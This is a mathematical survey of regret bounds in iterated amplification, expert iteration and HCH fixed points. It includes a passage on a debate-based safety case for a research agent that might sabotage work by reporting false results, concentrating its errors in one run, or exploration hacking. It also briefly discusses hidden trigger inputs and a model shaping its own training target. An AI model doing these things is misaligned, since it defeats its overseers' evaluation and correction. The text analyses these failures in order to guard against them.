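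The argument also needs a reason to believe that $M$ exists. Christiano proposed two kinds of evidence for this rather than specifying a comparison class. Some subtasks may stay equally difficult as the model advances, so developers can test those in advance. For the rest, Christiano would assume that machine learning is good enough to do something that matters in the world, then argue that the subtasks are not much harder than that. The second kind is weaker, because examining a very capable model for hidden flaws may well be harder than the work the model does.

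### Limited feedback

Running $\text{Amplify}(A)$ takes a lot of work, so it can score only some of $A$'s answers. If it scores a random fraction $x$, and $A$'s answers don't depend on which ones will be scored, the expected regret over all answers is $1/x$ times the expected regret over the scored ones. With a bound of order $\sqrt T$, scoring all of a million answers gives a total regret of about 1,000. Scoring 1% of them gives about 100 on the 10,000 scored answers, and so about 10,000 overall. The average regret per answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, which seems acceptable for 99% less scoring.

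Exploration is a more serious problem, because $A$ learns only the score of the answer it gave. The questioner had found a regret bound of $2\sqrt{d\log(d)\,T}$ for such problems, where $d$ is the number of options. If every possible model counts as an option, $d$ is exponentially large.

Christiano replied that the two $d$'s measure different things. The Exp4 algorithm separates them and has regret of order $\sqrt{K\log(N)\,T}$, where $N$ is the number of models in the comparison class, $K$ is the number of possible answers, and $T$ is the number of scores. Each score can be used to evaluate every model that would have given the same answer. With $2^{1000}$ models and ten possible answers, about 700,000 scores reduce average regret to 0.1, ignoring constants.

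That works for multiple-choice questions. A 20-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{80}$ possibilities, so $K$ is now the exponential term. Christiano hoped to avoid most of this search with demonstrations, since $\text{Amplify}(A)$ can show $A$ a good answer as well as score a bad one. Many reinforcement learning problems are also easier to explore than their size suggests. These are reasons for optimism, not proofs, and Christiano expected to find out by observing whether training worked. The questioner worried that, without a provable bound, a much harder case might come up later.

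### Regret that comes due after deployment

A regret bound may still allow 1,000 wrong answers in a row. To guard against this, Christiano would run the task 1,001 times, which would probably be a tiny fraction of the training run.

The questioner suggested using up this allowance before deployment. With a bound of $\sqrt T$, a learner that has reached the bound after a million steps can add only about 0.0005 of regret per step from then on, whatever inputs it receives. Christiano considered this infeasible because developers don't know the exact bound and would have to find every mistake the model could make.

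The model may therefore incur some regret after deployment, when its inputs change and it needs new feedback. If that feedback has to come from people, they may be far too slow, and developers would then have to hold the system back or run it with too little oversight. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He added that any machine learning system needs new data when its inputs change, though an unaligned system can get that data directly from the world.

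Christiano hoped to reduce the human's role to very simple questions that stay much the same as the world changes, or to remove the human altogether. Without relying on the regret bound, he put the chance of achieving this above 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

### Rare failures

An average can hide important failures. If a program has 1,000 characters and a model gets each one right with probability 0.999, independently, only 37% of its programs contain no error. Scoring whole programs would fix the measure but make each subtask harder. Even a good average over past decisions doesn't protect against a single action that disables the people who would have corrected it.

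Christiano's answer was to make robustness testing one of the tasks. About half of $\text{Amplify}(A)$'s work would be looking for inputs on which the current agent behaves badly. If $\text{Amplify}(A)$ fails at this task 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are useless, which is very different from an agent that fails catastrophically on 10% of inputs. More tests can make up for the useless ones. If six tests each independently miss a flaw with probability 0.1, the probability that all six miss it is one in a million.

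Tests by the same model are unlikely to be independent, since they may all miss the same flaw. The regret argument only partly addresses this because, as the questioner pointed out, a good average over all the agents that appear during training could still leave 1% of them flawed. Christiano would therefore freeze an agent that looked safe and test it for much longer. Every new test is then of the same agent, so $A$ would have a poor average if it kept missing a flaw. If $M$ can find the flaw, low regret means that $A$ must eventually find it too.

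If no learnable model can find the flaw, the bound allows $A$ to miss it forever. For instance, an agent might behave well unless its input contains one particular 20-digit number, and blind testing could require trying up to $10^{20}$ numbers. The case for robustness rests largely on Christiano's hope that an overseer with access to the agent's internal state could do better. If an agent has learned how to cause a catastrophe, learning to explain how it would do so might not be much harder.

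### Low stakes

Christiano's 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment* sets catastrophes aside to study the rest of the alignment problem. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can correct a model before its mistakes add up. Things could still go badly wrong in thousands of small steps that no human understands.

In the essay's formal version, $U_t(y)$ is the expected utility if the model outputs $y$ at time $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned model's output. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned decisions from time $t+1$ onwards, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$ in expectation. The terms in the following sum therefore cancel in pairs:

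$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big] = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T).$$

The right-hand side is what the world loses because the model was not aligned from the start. As in the performance-difference lemma, the losses from single decisions add up to the total loss. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change utility, and $k$ the number of steps before the model can learn from it. The goal is a total loss of order $\rho k\sqrt T$ over $T$ decisions. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and a million decisions, that comes to 0.1 per decision. If one decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ is as large as the total value at stake and the bound is useless.

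Standard gradient descent achieves such a bound when losses are convex and the aligned model is fixed, but neither condition holds here. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Christiano argues only informally that training will still compete with the best model it could have learned.

The aligned model in the sum is also a moving benchmark, because it is the aligned counterpart of the *current* model and has similar abilities. Christiano suggests treating it as a modification of the learner, as in Φ-regret. But the usual Φ-regret algorithm plays a fixed point of the modification. Here that would be a model that alignment leaves unchanged, which is already aligned, so finding one could be as hard as the original problem. The essay also suggests using the most competent aligned model from the end of training. That benchmark is fixed, though Christiano expects low regret to be harder to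 achieve against it.

### A safety case that depends on continued training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

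The agent learns through debate. One copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge rules on the claims at the end of the chain. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
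3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$, during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The third claim is where the sketch depends on the regret argument. Debate evaluates every answer and action during deployment, and the model retrains every $k$ steps with the same reward function as before. If the inputs change, the model may do worse for a while, but new training should correct it before much harm is done. Buhl and colleagues give a total regret of order

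$$\rho k\sqrt T + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The second term reflects the errors that debate does not catch, and more training does not remove it. With $\rho = k = 1$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and a million decisions, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. The regret is therefore linear in $T$, as it is for POLITEX when its value estimates have a permanent error.

The fourth claim is that these remaining errors are tolerable. Buhl and her co-authors assume that the agent chooses each error to do as much damage as possible, and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would need. Suppose it needs 50, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. If the errors were independent, a run with 50 of them would practically never happen. But an agent that concentrated its errors could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, with the same average.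 The error limit must therefore hold within each run, which is why, in the sketch, training continues while the agent works. The resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading one plan over many runs, which requires that it can't interfere with them.

In the 2018 exchange, the worry about exploration was that the model might not find good answers. Buhl and colleagues also worry about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. Its training would appear to have converged even though it had high regret relative to a debater that tried everything. One possible check is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it was probably not holding back. No robust method exists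 yet, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

They also don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind. Training should average out random errors by the human judges, but it won't remove systematic ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally because they tend to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas established safety engineering manages hazards throughout a system's life. That criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which starts by choosing a restricted setting and continues training during use.

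When a few errors can be catastrophic, the third and fourth claims fail because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, so that training can respond to a dangerous proposal before anyone is harmed. They expect this to help with the third claim but not to make the fourth hold completely, since even one bad action may be too many.

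## Students that improve their own teachers, 2017–2019

In 2017, two groups independently trained game-playing programs in a loop of amplification and distillation, with tree search in place of the human used in iterated amplification. The programs became very strong. Over the next two years, researchers published proofs about when such a loop improves and what low regret means inside it.

### Expert iteration

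*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presents a method called expert iteration and tests it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The teacher is a tree search and the student is a neural network. Each round has four steps.

1. The current network plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
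2. A tree search that uses this network chooses a move in each position.
3. A new network learns to predict the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the next search.

Without step 4 the teacher would stay the same, and the version that pools data from all rounds would be DAgger.

The search simulates 10,000 games before each move. Each simulation follows moves already explored, then plays at random until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The search favours moves with a high win rate and moves it has rarely tried. The network adds a bonus of $100\,p/(n+1)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the move and $n$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. For $p = 0.2$, the bonus starts at 20, far above any win rate, and falls to 0.02 after 999 simulations of that move. The search therefore follows the network's probabilities at first, then relies increasingly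 on the simulated results.

The first teacher was a plain search with no network. A network trained on 100,000 of its moves failed to predict the search's choice in nearly half of all positions. After training on 300,000 more moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search. Prediction errors are a poor guide to playing strength because many positions have several good moves.

Anthony and colleagues then put this network, the student, into the search that had taught it. The new search won 97% of games against the plain one, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The student had roughly equalled the plain search, so the new search was far stronger than both.

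The network improved in every later round, and late networks playing without search comfortably outperformed the searches from early rounds. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Its strength was still rising when training ended, so the process had not reached a fixed point.

Pooling labels from a changing teacher can make a student average old labels with new ones, as in the kart example. Pooling did no harm in Hex, where keeping all the data worked slightly better than keeping only the most recent 243,000 moves. One likely reason is that the dataset grew by 10% a round, so the last seven or eight rounds always supplied about half of it.

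### The gap in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the final program with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone played its most probable move. With a 2,130-point deficit, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search.

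Let a player's value be its chance of beating the 3,739-rated version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee. The network alone has a value of about 0.02, and the network with search almost 1. If a gap of this size persisted, regret to the current benchmark would grow by 0.98 a round, close to the maximum possible. Yet the network alone had improved from random moves to within 100 rating points of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search. The network improved because each search played so much better than the network inside it that copying the search imperfectly still made the network stronger.

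AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. The new network, playing with search, had to win at least 55% of its games against the current best network. Anthony and colleagues found that such a test required too much computation and that they didn't need it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the test and updated a single network continually.

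The rules decide who wins in all three programs, but AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's estimate of who will win rather than on random games played to the end. The network learns this estimate from the results of finished games. If a network overrates a position, the search may steer towards it, but the losses that follow become training data for the next network.

### Dual Policy Iteration

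Neither group proved that its loop would lead to improvement. *Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) analysed a general version in which a fast student and a slow teacher alternate. Round $t$ starts with the student $A_{t-1}$.

1. The teacher $B_t$ is the best policy that stays close to $A_{t-1}$. On average over the states $A_{t-1}$ visits, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions may differ by at most $\alpha$.
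2. The new student $A_t$ is the policy with the highest average advantage over $B_t$ in those same states. It must stay within $\beta$ of $A_{t-1}$ by the same measure.

Let $\Delta_t = V(B_t) - V(A_{t-1})$ be the teacher's gain over the old student. Let $g_t$ be the average advantage of $A_t$ over $B_t$ in the old student's states, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of this advantage in any one state. With values written as rewards instead of costs,

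$$V(A_t) - V(A_{t-1}) \;\ge\; \Delta_t + \frac{g_t}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\beta\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor of 2 comes from the proof and is missing from the printed theorem. The proof adds the teacher's gain over the old student to the new student's gain over the teacher. The last term, like the penalty in conservative policy iteration, accounts for the change in the states visited.

For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Delta_t = 0.5$, $g_t = 0.02$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the bound guarantees a gain of $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.5$. If $\beta$ increases to $0.05$, the last term grows from 0.2 to 1.0 and the bound allows a loss of 0.3.

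If $\alpha = 0$, the teacher is the old student, $\Delta_t$ is zero, and the method becomes conservative policy iteration. A teacher that differs from the old student adds $\Delta_t$ to the gain, so the student can improve much more per round. If the student only learns to copy the teacher's actions, as in DAgger, it can gain at most $\Delta_t$ in this analysis, minus what it loses through copying mistakes.

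The guarantee depends on conditions that practical systems may not meet. An exact optimiser always gives $\Delta_t \ge 0$, because the old student is one of its options. The same bound holds for a search that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the final positions with the student's exact values, by the same reasoning as for Howard's greedy policy. A search that uses a network's estimates has no such guarantee. If the student can represent the teacher and $\beta \ge \alpha$, the student can reach the teacher in one round, so $g_t \ge 0$. AlphaGo Zero's network couldn't represent its search, so $g_t$ was almost certainly negative, and progress depended on $\Delta_t$ being larger than that loss.

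Outside board games, the teacher also needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Sun and colleagues fit one to the student's recent experience, and the limit $\alpha$ keeps the teacher near the states where there are data. Their lower bound on the teacher's true gain subtracts one term for the model's error on those data and another for the teacher's moving away from them. With the constant in their proof, the second term is $8\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy within $\alpha$ of the student can't gain more than $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. The second term exceeds this maximum for any $\gamma$ above 1/8, so the bound can't guarantee that a teacher with a learned model improves on the student. The bound identifies the sources of error but greatly overstates their size in tasks where the method works.

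When the gains are small, a second theorem bounds how far the teacher can be from the optimum. It requires a student class rich enough to choose the best action in each state, and starting states that cover the states an optimal policy visits. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.01$, the coverage ratio is 10, and neither $\Delta_t$ nor $g_t$ exceeds 0.0001. The bound on the remaining loss is then 11, but no policy can have a value above 10, so tiny gains are weak evidence that the loop has reached a good policy.

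Sun and colleagues compared their method with conservative policy iteration on ten random problems of 1,000 states each, and with a version of TRPO on simulated helicopters and walking robots. Their method needed fewer samples in both comparisons, but each round took more computation.

### The converging-supervisor theorem

A student that has learned from a series of teachers will have many out-of-date labels. Balakrishna and colleagues asked how well such a student performs when measured against the final teacher.

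Let $\psi_t$ be the teacher in round $t$, which assigns one action to each state, such as a setting for every joint of a robot arm. Let $\pi_t$ be the student. The loss of a policy $\pi$ against a teacher $\psi$, measured on the states the student visits in round $t$, is

$$\ell_t(\pi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_t}}\,\lVert \pi(s)-\psi(s)\rVert^2.$$

Static regret to the teachers actually seen uses the label $\psi_t(s)$ in round $t$. Static regret to the final teacher uses $\psi_T(s)$ in every round:

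$$\text{Regret}_T(\psi_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi_t,\psi_T) - \min_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi,\psi_T).$$

If $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions, the theorem states that

$$\text{Regret}_T(\psi_T) \;\le\; \text{Regret}_T(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_T) \;+\; 4D\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_t}}\,\lVert \psi_T(s)-\psi_t(s)\rVert.$$

The proof replaces the actual labels with the final teacher's. Moving a label by a distance $x$ changes a squared error by at most $2Dx$, so the combined change in the student's loss and the benchmark's is at most $4Dx$. The benchmark is now the policy that best fits the final teacher's labels. This policy can't fit the actual labels better than the best policy for those labels does, so the student's regret to it on the actual labels is at most $\text{Regret}_T(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_T)$.

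DAgger keeps the first term sublinear for strongly convex losses, so the result depends on the sum of distances. If $D = 1$ and the teacher in round $i$ is $1/\sqrt{i}$ from the final one, the distances add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$ and the extra term is about $8\sqrt{T}$. The extra term then averages about 0.08 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.008 after a million.

Now suppose the teacher switches every round between two actions that are 0.1 apart. Half of the labels are 0.1 from the final teacher's, so the distances add up to $0.05T$ and the extra term is $0.2T$. The true regret is smaller but also linear, because a student that settles halfway between the two actions stays 0.05 from the final teacher, which adds 0.0025 to the regret every round.

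The extra term is sublinear however slowly the teacher converges, but slow convergence can keep it large for a long time. If the distance shrinks as $1/\ln i$, the term still adds about 0.3 per round after a million rounds.

### Dynamic regret and the continuity condition

Static regret counts the situations the student got into during its poor early attempts. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, give the example of a self-driving car that has low static regret because it follows lanes well, even though it avoids collisions badly. A car with low dynamic regret would be nearly as good as any policy in its class in the situations it currently gets into.

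Balakrishna and colleagues prove the same inequality for dynamic regret, with the same extra term. The first term is the difficult one, because dynamic regret to the teachers actually seen can be linear even when the teacher never changes. To rule this out, they add a continuity condition: a small change in the student's parameters must cause only a small change in the states it visits. A car on a wide road easily satisfies this condition, but on a narrow ridge, a slight change in steering can send the car over the edge, into states where its previous training is of little use.

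Continuity alone isn't enough, because the states must also change slowly relative to the curvature of the loss. Let $\theta_t$ be the student's parameters and $\theta_t^*$ the parameters that minimise the loss in round $t$. With a fixed teacher, Lee and colleagues show that

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1}^*-\theta_t^*\rVert \;\le\; \lambda\,\lVert \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b}{c},$$

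where $c$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $b$ measures how strongly the student's own changes affect it through the states visited. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the target moves less than the student does. Suppose the student jumps straight to the latest target in each round and $\lambda = 0.5$. If its first jump has length 1, the next is at most 0.5 and the one after that at most 0.25, so all the jumps together are shorter than 2. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the jumps can grow, and the student may swing back and forth without ever settling.

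A changing teacher also moves the student's target. Balakrishna and colleagues show that this adds a term proportional to the teacher's distance from the final teacher, which is sublinear if the teachers converge. If they do, the student that jumps to the latest target has sublinear dynamic regret to the final teacher whenever $\lambda < 1$, while gradient descent needs $\lambda$ to be further below 1.

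A designer usually can't change how a robot's movements respond to its policy, but can change the loss. Lee and colleagues' algorithm adapts the strength of a penalty on large parameters, which raises $c$ and so lowers $\lambda$. In simulations of pole balancing and walking, it reduced both dynamic regret and the swings between policies. But the penalty also pulls the student away from the teacher's actions, so the student's policy can become stable while imitating the teacher less accurately.

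### Robots with an improving teacher

Balakrishna and colleagues' experiments used a planner called PETS as the teacher. PETS learns a model of the robot's movements and simulates many possible action sequences before each move. In each round, the student acted, PETS updated its model from that experience and labelled the states the student had visited, and the student retrained with DAgger.

On two simulated tasks, reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed arm, the student closely matched its teacher and outperformed three standard reinforcement learning methods. It also did well at moving the instrument tips of a real da Vinci surgical robot to target positions, though it caught up more slowly when the robot used two arms. The neural networks worked even though their losses lack the strong convexity that the theorems require.

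The main benefit was speed, since the student needs no planning. The table gives the average time to choose the actions for one attempt at the task.

| Task | Teacher (PETS) | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 24.77 s | 0.29 s |
| Pushing, simulated | 57.77 s | 1.13 s |
| Surgical robot, one arm | 0.78 s | 0.036 s |
| Surgical robot, two arms | 0.88 s | 0.038 s |

The surgical robot accepts commands only at a limited rate, so a complete one-arm attempt sped up much less, from 8.43 to 5.54 seconds.

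### When the learner makes its own teacher

The converging-supervisor theorem treats convergence as a property of the teacher alone. In an amplification loop, the teacher is computed from the student, so its convergence depends on the loop, and guaranteeing it requires separate conditions.

In rock, paper, scissors, a loop can fail to converge even though every round looks like a success. Suppose the student starts by always playing rock. In each round, amplification finds the best reply to the current student, and the student copies that teacher perfectly. The first teacher plays paper, the second scissors and the third rock, so after three rounds the student is playing rock again and the cycle repeats. Every teacher beats the student it was built from in every game, so it would pass a test like AlphaGo Zero's. Regret to the current benchmark is always zero, but two thirds of the teachers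 differ from the final one, so the sum in the theorem grows linearly.

Even if the teachers converge, the theorem doesn't show that the final teacher performs the task well. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume the teacher improves, and their experiments support this assumption for planners that maximise a correct reward. But suppose the surgical robot's position sensor is always off by 5 millimetres. PETS could converge on moving the instrument to a point 5 millimetres from the target, and the student could learn to do the same. Static and dynamic regret to the final teacher would then both be sublinear, even though the instrument would always miss the target.

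## The fixed point of repeated amplification, 2016–2021

When a human is part of the teacher, the limit of an amplification loop depends on how that person uses the answers he gets. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted January 2016) describes the ideal case, in which Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

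In the notation of the training loop, the machine is a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\pi = \text{Amplify}(H, \pi).$$

At the fixed point, a perfect imitation of a human who consults $\pi$ is $\pi$ again. If distillation is perfect and the models in the loop stop changing, $A_t$ and $A_{t-1}$ become the same policy, and that policy solves the equation. This is why HCH is the natural candidate for the limit benchmark $B_\infty$. It depends only on the human and the consultation rules, such as how long the human may think and how many questions they may ask, so it stays the same while the learner changes.

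A real learner $P$ imitates imperfectly, and its errors get into the answers that Hugh consults. Christiano therefore defined $\text{HCH}^P$ as $P$'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^P$. This is the fixed point of a full round, including distillation errors. It can't be more capable than $P$, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because if Hugh is more guarded about what he accepts from the machine, the system can do less but is more likely to reflect his interests.

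### Whether a fixed point exists

The equation may have no solution if the machine always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose someone asks Hugh, "Will the machine answer no to this question?" Hugh puts the question to the machine and then gives the correct reply, which is always the opposite of the machine's answer. The machine therefore can't be imitating him.

Random answers avoid this problem. If the machine says yes with probability $p$, Hugh says yes with probability $1-p$, and the two match at $p = 1/2$. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to programs that can query an oracle about each other's outputs. One program queries the oracle about its own output, then returns the opposite. The oracle stays consistent by answering that query at random. The paper proves that some oracle is consistent for all programs with access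 to it at once.

One step of their argument carries over to HCH. Suppose there are finitely many possible questions and answers, and Hugh can consult the machine only a limited number of times. Then the probability of each of his answers is a polynomial in the machine's probabilities, so it changes continuously with them. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from this set of probabilities to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so at least one solution exists.

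The training loop may still never reach the fixed point. In the example, a loop that starts at $p = 0.9$ alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. There are only finitely many tables of answers, so a loop without randomness must eventually repeat one, which puts it at a fixed point or in a cycle, though this could take a very long time.

### More than one fixed point

The equation may also have too many solutions. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged and relays the reply, every policy satisfies it. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the user cousin_it raised a more worrying case, in which a "universal answer" brainwashes Hugh into giving that same answer.

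Suppose Hugh consults the machine before he answers any question, and let X be a text that persuades him to reply with X, whatever the question. A machine that always replies X is then a fixed point, because Hugh reads X and writes X. A sensible policy may be another fixed point for the same Hugh. The machine imitates Hugh perfectly at both, so regret to the current benchmark is zero at both and cannot be used to choose between them.

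Christiano agreed that Hugh alone doesn't determine HCH if "the queries aren't well-founded", meaning that some chains of subquestions never end. He thought that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method to find the right solution by itself.

The fixed point is unique if Hugh's queries are well-founded. A question has level 0 if Hugh answers it without help, level 1 if he consults the machine only about level-0 questions, and so on. Every fixed point gives Hugh's own answers at level 0. Hugh therefore gets the same help from every fixed point at level 1 and gives the same answers, and the same argument applies at each higher level. Two fixed points can disagree only about questions that have no level.

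HCH can also be defined one layer at a time. Let $H_0$ be Hugh alone, and let $H_n = \text{Amplify}(H, H_{n-1})$. Each layer consults the one below it, so by induction every $H_n$ is unique. Rafael Harth, another commenter, described the version for a trained predictor, where each layer needs its own training run and the limit would need infinitely many. Iterated amplification works in much the same way, since $A_0$ learns from the human alone. X can then enter only if some copy of Hugh writes it without having read it, or if distillation produces it by mistake.

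In practice, Hugh also needs a rule for when to stop asking. The commenter Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass along a record of how finely he has already divided a question. A stricter rule is a recursion budget. Hugh might start with 1,000 consultations to divide among his subquestions, and a copy with a budget of zero has to answer alone.

Random stopping also works if the stopping probability is high enough. Suppose Hugh asks ten subquestions, and each copy who receives one must answer alone with probability 0.92. On average, 0.8 copies out of every ten can consult further, so the expected number of people who consult is $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$. Each of them asks ten copies, so the expected total is 51 people, including Hugh. If the stopping probability is only 0.5, the number who consult grows fivefold per layer on average, and the process may never end.

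### Attractors

A finite tree of consultations can still spread a bad answer. Suppose each copy of Hugh has a 0.001 probability of writing X on his own, and anyone who reads X repeats it. If each copy asks ten subquestions, the top answer is X if even one copy in the tree writes X.

| Layers below the top | People in the tree | Chance that the top answer is X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 111 | 10.5% |
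| 3 | 1,111 | 67% |
| 4 | 11,111 | over 99.99% |

A limit of 100 consultations would keep the chance just under 10%, but would rule out most of the work that makes a large tree useful. The calculation assumes the lapses are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one person.

X is an extreme case of an attractor, a set of answers that leads its readers to write answers from the same set. Less dramatic patterns may have a similar effect: alarmed subanswers may make Hugh's own answer more alarmed, and one framing of a problem may keep him from trying another. These patterns could last longer than a magic phrase, because Hugh's ordinary habits tend to reverse small departures from them. Careful reasoning could also be an attractor, if clear subanswers help Hugh write clearly.

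The starting point can determine which attractor the process reaches. Suppose Hugh asks three copies the same yes-or-no question and adopts the majority answer. If each copy is independently wrong with probability $p$, Hugh is wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Four rounds reduce an error rate of 0.3 to 0.005, while five rounds raise an error rate of 0.6 to 0.97. If the process starts from Hugh alone, the error rate converges to 0 only if he is right more than half the time.

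### The case for HCH as a target

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether each proposal has outer alignment, meaning that people would like a model that did perfectly on its training objective. For amplification by imitation, Hubinger takes the perfect model to be HCH and thinks there is a good chance of making it safe. HCH consists entirely of humans, and the developers can control what those humans do. All the optimisation should therefore come from people trying to answer questions, and none from "memetic selection", where ideas prevail because they spread well. He accepts that people in the tree might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, but thinks there are ways to address this.

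This argument is reasonable for a tree that starts from the human alone, where every answer goes back to someone who worked on a question. It is much weaker for the machine that always answers X. Hugh would write each of those answers himself, but only because he had just read X, and nobody reasoned their way to it. The imitation loss is zero there as well. The table also shows that memetic selection can happen in a tree of only humans, so the developers' instructions would have to prevent it.

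Hubinger's claim about the limit assumes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A finite training run may produce a model that matches HCH on familiar questions and does something else on unfamiliar ones. Hubinger therefore proposes that the amplified model inspect the current one for deception or other dangerous behaviour whenever the target changes.

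He also mentions that a model might influence its own target. A model that chose its outputs for their consequences might make them simpler and less useful, so that the human who consults it would be easier to predict. He would like to verify that the model is "myopic", meaning that it chooses outputs by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores their consequences. His main reason is that this would rule out deception.

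Safety aside, HCH may not be very capable. Hubinger points out that it will fail at problems that require flashes of insight if a tree of people can't reproduce them. In a comment on Christiano's essay, cousin_it asked what ten layers of people could do if each person had one day and ten questions. For a slightly stronger version of the scheme, Christiano guessed roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", though he said most people were less optimistic. The people in such a tree do about 1.1 billion days of work in total, or three million years, but each works for only a day, and cousin_it replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

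### Distance from the ideal sequence

Suppose the ideal sequence, with perfect distillation in every round, would produce a good result. A real training run has errors in every round, and the question is whether they stay small or grow.

Let $A_n^*$ be the ideal model after $n$ rounds and $A_n$ the real one, with the same starting model. Let $d$ be the distance between two policies, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers to any question. Assume that distillation adds a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and that amplification multiplies any existing distance by at most $L$. The real teacher is $B_n = \text{Amplify}(H, A_{n-1})$, and $A_n^* = \text{Amplify}(H, A_{n-1}^*)$, so

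$$d(A_n, A_n^*) \;\le\; d(A_n, B_n) + d(B_n, A_n^*) \;\le\; \varepsilon + L\,d(A_{n-1}, A_{n-1}^*).$$

The two sequences start together, so the distance after $n$ rounds is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For $L = 0.9$, the bound rises towards a limit of 0.10. For $L = 1$, it reaches 1.0 after 100 rounds, where it is useless because no two policies can be more than 1.0 apart. For $L = 1.2$, it is 0.26 after ten rounds and passes 1.0 in the seventeenth.

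Approximate policy iteration has a recursion of the same form, with the discount factor in place of $L$. A discount factor is always below 1, but $L$ depends on how Hugh uses the answers he gets. If he asks $k$ questions and any wrong answer makes his own wrong, $L$ can be as large as $k$. In the shuffling task from the 2018 experiment, the program asked two questions and needed both answers to be right, so the error rate could double at each step. Checking answers against each other lowers $L$. With the majority vote, $L$ is below 0.3 as long as the error rate stays under 5%. Random stopping also lowers $L$. With ten questions and a stopping probability of 0.92, $L$ is at most 0.8.

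If $L$ is below 1, amplification is a contraction. It then has exactly one fixed point, so the machine that always outputs X and a sensible machine can't both be fixed points. The ideal sequence approaches the fixed point from any starting policy, and the real models end up within $\varepsilon/(1-L)$ of HCH. Some guarantees for self-rewarding language models also depend on a contraction.

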